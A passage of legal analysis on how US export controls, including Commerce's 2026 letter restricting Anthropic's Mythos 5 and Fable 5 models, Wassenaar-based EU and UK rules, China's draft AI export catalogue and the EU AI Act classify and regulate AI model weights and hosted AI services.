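Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This one was unusual because it applied to every foreign person in the world and to products that no export restriction had covered before.

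The letter named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model", and gave no ECCN. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), if the models themselves are the controlled items, this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. "Model" could mean the weights file, the file together with its code, or the running service with its filters and user accounts. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. If some of that blocking came from filters outside the weights, the two products might share most of their weights, and a rule about weights could hardly have treated them as differently as Lutnick did on 26 June.

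Commerce didn't need to cite an ECCN in the letter, because BIS can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including unlisted EAR99 items, if it is worried enough about who will use the item. So Commerce didn't have to decide whether a model is software or technology, but it did have to assume that a model is one or the other, since otherwise there would be no item to license. Mayer Brown points out that technology is by definition information for developing, producing or using another item, and that Commerce doesn't identify that other item in the letter.

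Lutnick could in theory have relied on ECCN 4E091. The Harvard essay treats that entry as gone by then, but BIS had only promised not to enforce it and didn't remove it until November 2026. The entry would have been a good basis for controlling the weights but a poor one for controlling customers' access to the models, because BIS had written in 2025 that its rule put no new restrictions on access through an API.

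Instead, Lutnick cited two other provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis. But the requirement also covered people in Britain and Canada. Commerce's best answer is probably the risk of diversion, since a user in China can reach an online service through a third country under a false name. That would justify controls well beyond the listed countries, but it hardly explains why Anthropic needed a licence for a Canadian researcher it employed in San Francisco.

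The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An interim control can suit an urgent case, but it is less clear that anyone had properly identified the two models as an emerging technology. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the same section requires. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had similar abilities and remained unrestricted.

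Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that BIS doesn't "necessarily" put "is informed" letters through the interagency process it uses for licences (S&P Global, 2026). That may well be right for an ordinary letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't settle the question about section 4817, where Congress wrote the consultation into the statute.

### What BIS had told cloud companies

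BIS answers companies' questions in advisory opinions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* page still lists three on cloud computing.

In the earliest, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) answered a company's question about firms that let customers store data and run programs on the firms' computers over the internet. BIS wrote that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. Sending a customer unpublished software or a private manual for using the service would still count as an export.

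BIS also considered the data that a customer's computation produces, the closest thing in the opinion to a chatbot's answer. It concluded that the provider doesn't export these data, because the customer gets the main benefit from them. The definition requires an exporter to be in the United States, so a customer abroad can't be one either, and on this reasoning the data can leave the country without an exporter.

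The comparison with AI is limited. The provider in 2009 couldn't see what its customers were running, and the customers supplied their own data, whereas an AI developer supplies the program, the weights and much of the knowledge in the answer. BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

The January 2011 opinion dealt with foreign IT administrators at a cloud provider who had access to customers' controlled technology. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) reports that BIS concluded the provider needed no deemed-export licence for them because it was not the exporter. The law firm noted that this seems to conflict with the idea of a deemed export, and warned that the customer might be responsible instead. The opinion would have been of little use to Anthropic's foreign researchers, who work on their employer's weights rather than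 a customer's files.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to addressing a hosted model. It concerned online stores whose customers use all of an application's features on a server without downloading it, sending in data and getting processed data back. BIS found no export of software, so even certain foreign government users of restricted encryption programs needed no licence. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

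BIS's remark makes the choice between software and technology matter again. If the example model is software, the 2014 opinion fits the customer in Delhi almost exactly, and the company has exported nothing. If the model is technology, BIS has some room to call the customer's use an export, though probably not much. The remark most likely means that the processed data might themselves be controlled technology, such as a drawing of a listed machine. BIS probably didn't mean that technology on a server in Virginia is exported to everyone who uses it.

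### How access might count as an export

Commerce never published its legal reasoning, so lawyers have had to reconstruct it.

On one reading, the hosted model is technology, and letting a foreign person use it transfers that technology. Supporters can argue that export controls exist to keep capabilities out of certain hands, and that someone who can question a model all day has much of what the weights would provide. Rozenshtein agrees that the weights fit export law best, but observes that they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary users. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The definition of release favours the critics, because it requires somebody to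 reveal something, and a user can benefit from a model without learning how to build one.

Commerce could reply that users *can* learn how to build a model through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay anticipates this argument and responds that most users never attempt distillation, and that BIS has said potential access is not a release. The essay also draws a comparison with software, where the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, recover source code from it.

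The comparison with object code works for foreign users inside the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code would be an export. A better reason to doubt the distillation theory is the amount of text involved. Suppose a rival laboratory wants a billion tokens of the example model's output, and an average answer is 1,000 tokens long:

10⁹ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁶ answers

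If distilling a model from a million answers turns access into a release, it is hard to say which answer releases the model. A student who asked twenty questions a day would need about 137 years to collect that many, so the student's questions would not release it. The theory could support a licence requirement for bulk access or for access by particular laboratories, but it gives poor support to a rule that covers every foreign person from the first question.

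Rozenshtein's third possibility is that the individual outputs are technology. This avoids the difficulty about release, since each answer plainly reaches the user, and an answer that explains how to develop a controlled cyberattack tool could well be "information necessary" for a controlled item. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not their outputs, and named no controlled items that the outputs might help with. It adds that answers nobody has requested yet are again only potential access. This theory has the strongest support in the regulations, but it would naturally lead to a rule about certain answers, while most of what people ask a chatbot for is homework, contracts and ordinary code. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, because Anthropic's filters don't work well enough, a claim the two sides dispute.

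The Harvard essay also suggests that the exclusion for published software might have protected Anthropic. That seems mistaken, because the exclusion applies when the public can get an item and pass it on, and Anthropic's customers could do neither with the models.

BIS had another power that doesn't depend on treating access as an export. It noted in the 2009 opinion that even a service outside the EAR needs a licence if a US provider knows it will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. The regulations now similarly restrict support for some foreign military-intelligence activities. A letter on that basis might have stopped Anthropic from serving particular users, but it would not have justified cutting off programmers in Canada. Treasury sanctions already cover some cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard essay, they would have been an even weaker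 basis, partly because the statute behind them exempts "informational materials".

### The lawsuit and the hearing

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington. Anthropic was not a party to the case, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction while the case continued. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during the shutdown.

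According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute that underlies sanctions, that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and that the model and its outputs were "informational materials". The claim that Commerce lacked the power to act was probably the most promising, because Congress has exempted BIS's decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.

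No judge ruled on these arguments. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The next developer to receive such a letter can make the same arguments, but neither side will have a precedent to cite.

Kessler's testimony in July didn't reveal which theory the government held. Kessler said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of "the dissemination of the model", a phrase that fits distributing a file better than running a service on one company's servers. The president's June executive order lets developers volunteer to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler made this sound less voluntary by telling the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order.

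### Remote access in a bill and a published rule

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending at the end of June and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power, and Rozenshtein makes much the same point. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. If the bill became law, it would no longer matter whether using a hosted model amounts to a release, but someone would still have to decide whether the model is an item at all.

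BIS took a different approach to chips in foreign data centres by regulating their supply. Under the rule it issued on 16 November 2026, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. Supplying the chips is an export, reexport or transfer under any interpretation, so BIS didn't need to claim that renting them out is one.

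The rule applies above 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, manages about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Training the example model on 760 of these chips, at 40 percent of their top speed, would take more than twelve years. The same chips could run 58 copies of the finished model, at 13 chips each. The threshold therefore targets training and very large services, and a customer who only wants to use a model can stay far below it.

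*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not overturn it. The opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 are therefore still the best guide to hosted models.

| | Letter of 12 June 2026 | Remote Access Security Act | Rule issued 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Giving foreign persons two named models, including by online access | Remote access to items under the EAR, if BIS makes rules on it | Supplying advanced chips for certain data centres |
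| Whom it is meant to keep out | Every foreign person | Foreign persons, as BIS decides | Companies from Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| Form | Private letter to one company | Statute | Published rule, open to comment |
| Status | Withdrawn 30 June 2026 | Passed the House; pending when last reported, in June 2026 | In force |

### Hosting a model or publishing it

The example company keeps its weights closed and serves customers in forty countries. Under the cloud opinions it ordinarily needs no licence for this, but it now has to plan for a letter restricting access that could arrive on a Friday evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Most online services have, at best, a user's location, which does not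 show that the engineer in San Francisco is Indian or that a tourist in Rome is American. A company that had checked every user's passport could have kept its American customers through the June shutdown, although the check would probably have driven many of them away.

If the company publishes the weights instead, a later letter has almost no effect, because published weights are outside the EAR and the company can't switch off other people's copies. Commerce therefore has more power over a model that its developer can monitor and withdraw than over one whose weights are public.

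A letter is more dangerous for the company if it arrives before publication, because the weights are still subject to the EAR and an order worded like Lutnick's would require a licence to send them anywhere abroad. The company could answer that publishing the weights takes them outside the EAR and that BIS has never required permission to publish, but it would be arguing with a department that had just threatened to prosecute it. Meanwhile, its foreign engineers would lose access to the weights they were preparing for release, as they would at a company that only hosts its models.

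Few companies that depend on subscription revenue will publish their best model to avoid a letter they may never receive. The voluntary review is much less of a burden, perhaps a month's delay, and since Kessler's testimony they have had a good reason to use it.

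## Export lists outside the United States: Europe, Britain and China

The US definitions of software and technology largely follow those that the United States and other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on. The arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on civilian items with military uses. EU countries and Britain work from the same list, so classifying a weights file raises much the same questions there as in the United States. China isn't a member. In October 2026 its government proposed controls on AI models that would make several of those questions unnecessary and would treat even an open release as a kind of export.

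### The shared list and its two notes

The Wassenaar list has legal force only when members put it into their own legislation. Members change the list by consensus, so a shared entry for model weights would need the agreement of every member, including Russia. The EU's list, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, combines Wassenaar's controls with those of several agreements on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In Britain's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), the letter W marks the entries that come from Wassenaar.

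Two general notes limit what the entries cover. One is the General Technology Note, which Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, reproduces. Under this note, the list controls technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, even if that technology can also be used for an unlisted item. The note exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. With a few exceptions, it also exempts the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that is unlisted or already cleared for export.

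The General Software Note, in the EU version published on EU Monitor, overrides all software entries in categories 1 to 9. It exempts from control software generally available to the public, software in the public domain, and the minimum object code needed to run items already cleared for export.

The software note has no exemption for basic research, so the choice between software and technology matters here too. Suppose a Dutch university trains a network in a basic physics project, and the network falls within a listed entry. If its weights are technology, the researchers may be able to use the basic research exemption to send them to a colleague in Brazil before publication, but they can't rely on that exemption if the weights are software.

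In both notes, "in the public domain" describes technology or software that someone has made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions do not disqualify it. This definition is much like that of "published" in section 734.7 of the US regulations, so an open-weight licence that meets the US definition should meet this one too. GNU, a project that develops free software, once feared that a new version of the Wassenaar text would restrict the export of free programs. After reading it, the project concluded that the exception seemed to cover free software, but added that no lawyer had checked this.

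### When weights fall within a shared entry

The US entry 4E091 named weights, but BIS created it without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree on it. Under the entries those members share, weights are generally controlled only as technology or software for something else on the list. The word "weights" appears in the list's description of "neural computers", but that description covers machines whose hardware can adjust the strength of its own connections, not files of model weights.

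The entries on *intrusion software* are a more likely route. Intrusion software is, roughly, a program that gets past a computer's defences undetected to take data or run commands. The list covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing it. Suppose a security firm in Tallinn fine-tunes a small model solely to write intrusion software. If weights are software, the weights file looks specially designed to generate intrusion software. If they are technology, the firm could argue that nobody can learn to develop anything by reading the file. A regulator would answer that the file contains what the developer needs, whether or not a person can read it.

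A general chatbot might write the same programs when asked, but it fits the software entry much less well because nobody designed it specially for that purpose. As with the network that controls a chipmaking machine, the shared list covers narrow models better than powerful ones.

### Applying the list in the EU and Britain

The EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) requires a licence to export listed items from the EU's customs territory. Exporting includes transmitting software or technology electronically to people outside the EU, as well as "making available in an electronic form" such material to them. Sending listed weights from Dublin to London or Singapore is therefore an export, but sending them to Paris ordinarily is not.

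EU law has no general equivalent of the US deemed export. If the example company's Indian engineer worked in Dublin, the engineer could open a listed weights file there without an export licence. The company would need to consider an export licence before letting the engineer open the same file remotely from Delhi.

The meaning of "making available" is less clear for a hosted model. It probably requires that the customer be able to obtain the software or technology itself, as someone with a login to a file server can. A customer in Delhi who uses a chatbot running in Dublin gets only its answers, though one could argue that the developer has still made its software available to that customer. The question matters only if the model is listed or some other control applies to it.

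Britain kept an older version of the EU regime when it left the Union. According to the *UK export control list 2025*, its dual-use list sits in the retained Regulation 428/2009, which the government last amended in 2025. That regulation also counts making software or technology available electronically as an export, though a transfer from London to Paris now crosses the border of the control regime. (Northern Ireland still follows the EU regulation.)

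Both regimes also have a *catch-all*, which lets officials require a licence for an unlisted item. Under article 4 of the EU regulation, a national authority can require one if the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it. The US letter to Anthropic relied on a broadly similar power, but article 4 would be a poor basis for blocking every foreign user of a chatbot, because it depends on a particular end use.

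Publication may offer less protection under the EU's catch-all, article 4, than it does in the United States. The public-domain exemptions are in the notes to the control list, and article 4 covers items that aren't on the list, so read literally, the exemptions don't apply to it. A company that knowingly sent a published model to a foreign missile programme might therefore need a licence under EU law, even though the programme could have downloaded the file itself.

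Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items on its own for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power for certain chipmaking machines in 2023. A government could control weights the same way without persuading the other Wassenaar members. But companies can generally move unlisted items freely within the EU, so a developer could avoid the control by copying its weights to a neighbouring country and exporting them from there. Article 10 partly closes this gap by letting the neighbour's authority require a licence based on the first country's list.

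### Whether first publication is an export

The public-domain definition covers material that someone has already made available. It doesn't settle whether a developer needs a licence to publish listed material. BIS seems to require no approval to publish, but a Dutch court once took the view that the EU rules do.

The virologist Ron Fouchier found mutations that let bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*. The Dutch government insisted that he get an export licence before sending the manuscript abroad. Fouchier obtained one under protest, then challenged the requirement. In 2013 a district court ruled for the government and held that neither the public-domain exemption nor the basic-research exemption applied. An appeal court later set the judgment aside on procedural grounds, so it isn't a precedent.

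Its reasoning would still be awkward for open-weight developers if European governments ever listed weights. Posting a file on a public website makes it available to people outside the EU, which fits the definition of an export, and the file isn't in the public domain until it is posted. A developer could reply that the exemption takes effect at the same moment as the posting. But the government's reading is closer to the text, and it keeps the control from being pointless, since otherwise anyone refused a licence could publish the file instead.

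### The models in China's draft

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 entries to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked the proposal to competition with Washington, while the ministry said it was routine and aimed at no particular country.

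Officials had been discussing restrictions since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before any decision, described options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. For open models, the draft is much closer to light registration.

China's export catalogue lists only technology, so nobody has to decide whether weights are technology or software, or identify another item that the weights are information about. The regulations behind the catalogue define exporting technology as transferring it out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The important distinction is between technology and products, because the ministry does not apply the controls to products made with listed technology.

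The ministry didn't mention weights in its announcement or its published answers to journalists. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) refers to the "core technologies" of large models. Weights are almost certainly among these, since the ministry says deploying a restricted model abroad can count as an export, and deploying a model requires its weights.

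Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the conditions for models. The draft would ban exports of models that provide services after training on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security and the economy. It would restrict models trained on "important data", one level down. It would also restrict the core technology of any model that meets one of these tests:

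- at least 10²⁶ operations of computation;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability among the top ten in the world.

The two tests based on data apply regardless of a model's size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account. A model small enough for a laptop could therefore be banned from export because of its training data. An inspector couldn't reliably identify that data from the weights file, so enforcement would depend on the developer's records.

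The parameter test catches sparse models that a count of operations would miss. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

That is about an eighth of the threshold for operations, but the model is restricted because of its parameter count. Quantising the model would shrink the file without changing that count.

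The ranking test can cover a model that is neither large nor expensive to train. It also gives exporters less certainty, because a model that ranks eighth in October may rank fifteenth by spring even if no one has changed it. Exporters would need to know which ranking counts and on what date.

Rong applies the tests to actual models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below it but ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so its developer can't rely on the exemption for technology that is already public.

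Agents have their own entries. One covers planning technology that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing up the job and 90 percent success on the subtasks. Others cover systems that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once or use at least 200 outside tools, again with minimum success rates. These results depend on the weights as well as the code around them. The same planning code might complete 95 percent of its subtasks with a strong model and 70 percent with a weak one, so a developer who exports only the code may not know whether an entry covers it.

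### Sending a model abroad and serving it from China

A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Deploying a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but offering the same model through an API, an app, a website or an online software service does not.

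The distinction depends on whether the weights are transferred. A company in Hangzhou that answers questions from Brazil keeps the weights in Hangzhou, but if it installs the model on a Brazilian bank's own machines, the bank has a copy. This is close to the position BIS took in 2025 and very different from the letters to Anthropic, which restricted access itself. A rule based on transferring weights does not solve the problem of distillation.

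Under the draft, a Chinese developer that puts a restricted model on its own overseas cloud, where it keeps control, can get an *automatic licence*, which the ministry grants more or less on filing. If the Brazilian bank wanted its own copy, perhaps for privacy reasons, that copy would have to go through the ordinary licence procedure.

The ministry also excludes "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices. This exclusion is harder to reconcile with its test, because an app that runs a model on a phone in Brazil has sent weights to Brazil. Presumably officials mean small versions of restricted models, which have only part of the original's ability. The spokesperson gave no size limit. Even when quantised, the example model is far too large for a phone, but it would fit on an expensive workstation.

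A change of ownership can count as an export even if nobody moves a file. Under the interim rules, a company must register when the owner or actual controller of listed technology becomes a foreign entity. Rong connects the draft to the case of Manus, an AI agent whose developer moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy the company that December for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. A control that applied only when weights crossed the border could fail to cover a sale like this one, particularly if the buyer left the servers in place.

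### Open release and the duty to register

The draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Rong concludes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls outside the new controls because its developer has published the complete weights under the permissive MIT licence. Open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max also fall outside the controls, but any stronger version that a developer has not released is covered.

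A new open release is still controlled, but the ministry offers an automatic licence for it. The first posting is therefore an export that needs permission, while later copies need none. The burden may be small, since a developer files a form and publishes soon afterwards, much as an American who posts non-standard encryption code notifies the government. But the ministry could stop offering automatic licences for a particularly dangerous model, and the developer would then have to apply in the ordinary way before posting it. BIS doesn't appear to have an equivalent power.

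The automatic licence presumably doesn't help with models in the banned group. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technology but will not be able to export prohibited technology at all. If someone posts a banned model, the exclusion for technology that is "already" public would seem to cover every later copy. Stolen weights lead to the same odd result under the US rules.

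Registration began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. If they think it is, they must tell the Ministry of Commerce who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in other cases that the ministry specifies. It also covers exports already under way on 16 October.

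These triggers depend more on legal rights than on where a file is stored. A company that copies its weights to its own servers in Frankfurt hasn't clearly transferred ownership or licensed them, so it may not have to register yet, although the final catalogue would cover the deployment. If a German subsidiary runs the servers, the parent has probably licensed the model to it and should register.

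An open licence lets people abroad use the weights, so an open release fits the second trigger, and early practice supports this reading. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. These two cases in the first week show that the procedure can be quick, but both companies are prominent, and a smaller developer may not get the same attention.

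### The example model under each regime

Suppose the example model's developer is in Dublin, London or Hangzhou, and wants to give the closed weights to an independent company in Singapore.

If the developer exports the file from Dublin or London, the shared entries probably don't cover it, because a general-purpose chatbot isn't specially designed or required for anything on the list. The developer still has to check for national controls and for signs of a weapons or military use. If the export is from Hangzhou, the model's 500 billion parameters are a quarter of the draft's parameter threshold, but its training exceeds the limit for operations, so its core technology is restricted. The sparse version, with a tenth of the operations, would be restricted only if it ranked in the top ten or its training data triggered the restriction.

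| Developer's location | Weights sent privately to Singapore | Weights posted openly |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin (EU) | Ordinarily no licence; catch-all and national controls may apply | Ordinarily no licence |
| London (UK) | Ordinarily no licence; catch-all and national controls may apply | Ordinarily no licence |
| Hangzhou, interim rules from 16 October 2026 | Register first | Register first |
| Hangzhou, if the draft takes effect unchanged | Ordinary licence | Automatic licence for the first release; later copies free |

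If the shared entry covers the Tallinn firm's small model for writing intrusion software, the firm needs a licence to send it to Singapore and, on the Dutch court's reasoning, to post it for the first time. A Chinese firm with the same model could face a complete ban on both, because the draft's prohibited group includes technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. The ban could apply even though the model is far below the thresholds for computation and parameters.

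## The EU AI Act: a model is not yet a system

The EU AI Act covers AI models and AI systems, with different duties for each. Nobody has to decide whether a weights file is software, technology or data to apply it. If the example model's developer were in Dublin, it would still have to check the dual-use list before exporting the weights. To determine its duties under the AI Act, it would have to know whether it had supplied a model, a system or both to people in the EU.

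### Three definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

A *general-purpose AI model* is an AI model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform many different tasks and can become part of many different products, regardless of how the developer releases it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A *general-purpose AI system* is an AI system that is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

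The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model begins with the words "an AI model", which the Act does not define. Under Recital 97, which only partly fills this gap, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (quoted in Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*). A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

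The example model's weights, stored in a data centre, are therefore a model or most of one. The company's chatbot, with its website, accounts and filters, is a general-purpose AI system. The Lyon firm's app, which uses the same model to advise patients on medication, is also an AI system, but probably not a general-purpose one, because it has only one purpose.

The word "weights" appears in the Act among the parameters that a developer must publish to qualify for the open-source exemption in Article 53(2). But the Act's duties don't depend on whether weights are software, technology or data. The Act treats a model much as EU law treats a lift or a toy, as something a company supplies to the European market.

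### Placing a model on the market

A company *places a model on the market* when it first makes the model available in the EU. It makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. Recital 97 gives four examples of how this can happen: software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add several more, including cloud services, a copy on a customer's own machines, and a chatbot on a website or in an app store. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

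An export rule applies when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person, and it can apply again with every copy. A developer places a given model on the EU market only once, and can do so without moving the weights. The table is based on the assumptions that the weights are technology under the US rules, that the Californian company is acting commercially, and that the model is new to the EU.

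| What the company does | US export rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the closed weights to its own data centre in Ireland | Export | Not a placing on the market in itself |
| Lets its Indian engineer in San Francisco open the file | Deemed export | Not a placing on the market |
| Answers questions from customers in Paris on servers in California | No export, under BIS's cloud opinions | Placing on the market |
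| Sends the weights to a customer in Singapore | Export | Not a placing on the EU market in itself |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Outside the EAR once published | Placing on the market |

The sale to Singapore can still lead to duties in Europe if the customer builds the model into an app and sells the app in Germany. When the app arrives, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market and the Californian company as its provider, even though the company itself has sold nothing in Europe. The company can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the Singaporean firm becomes the model's provider. The company can thus shift these duties by contract more easily than an exporter can sign away its duty to get a licence.

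### Models that never leave the company

If a developer uses its model only in its own chatbot, the model still counts as placed on the market under recital 97 once the chatbot is available there. The developer then has the duties for models as well as those for systems. Otherwise the largest developers could avoid the model rules by selling only finished products.

In-house use is harder to classify. The recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Conversely, under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to what it supplies to third parties, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trains its own model to assess loan applications would be covered,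 but a company whose model only summarises staff meeting minutes would not, unless somebody used the summaries to decide on promotions.

A laboratory that uses its strongest model only to write code for its public chatbot falls somewhere in between. It could argue that the model isn't essential because its engineers would otherwise have written the code. That argument becomes less convincing as the model does more of the work.

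The laboratory might also use the model only for research on its successor. The Act's definition excludes research use before release, and Recital 97 confirms that the exclusion ends once the model reaches the market. But another sentence in the recital says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. A regulator could rely on that word to apply the duties to a powerful model that nobody outside the laboratory can use. The better reading is probably narrower, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

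The exclusion is narrower than it looks for a model the laboratory intends to release. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities, and expects developers of the most capable models to assess risks from then on.

### Who owes what

| Level | Main duties | Who owes them | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model (Article 53) | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 |
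| General-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Also evaluations, risk reduction, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Systems that talk to people or generate content (Article 50) | Telling people they are dealing with AI; marking synthetic output | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026; marking by 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| High-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security | Mainly the provider of the system; some duties fall on the deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

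A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a hospital in Lille gives its patients the Lyon firm's app, the Californian company is the provider of the model, the Lyon firm is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer. A patient using the app at home has no obligations under the Act.

Deployers have a few transparency duties of their own. According to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a deployer must tell people when it uses a system to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric data.

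High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some products that already need an outside safety assessment. The rules apply to the first group from December 2027 and to the second from August 2028. The Lyon app belongs to the second group if it counts as a medical device that needs such an assessment. The example model itself is never "high-risk" in this sense, however dangerous it may be, because the term applies only to systems.

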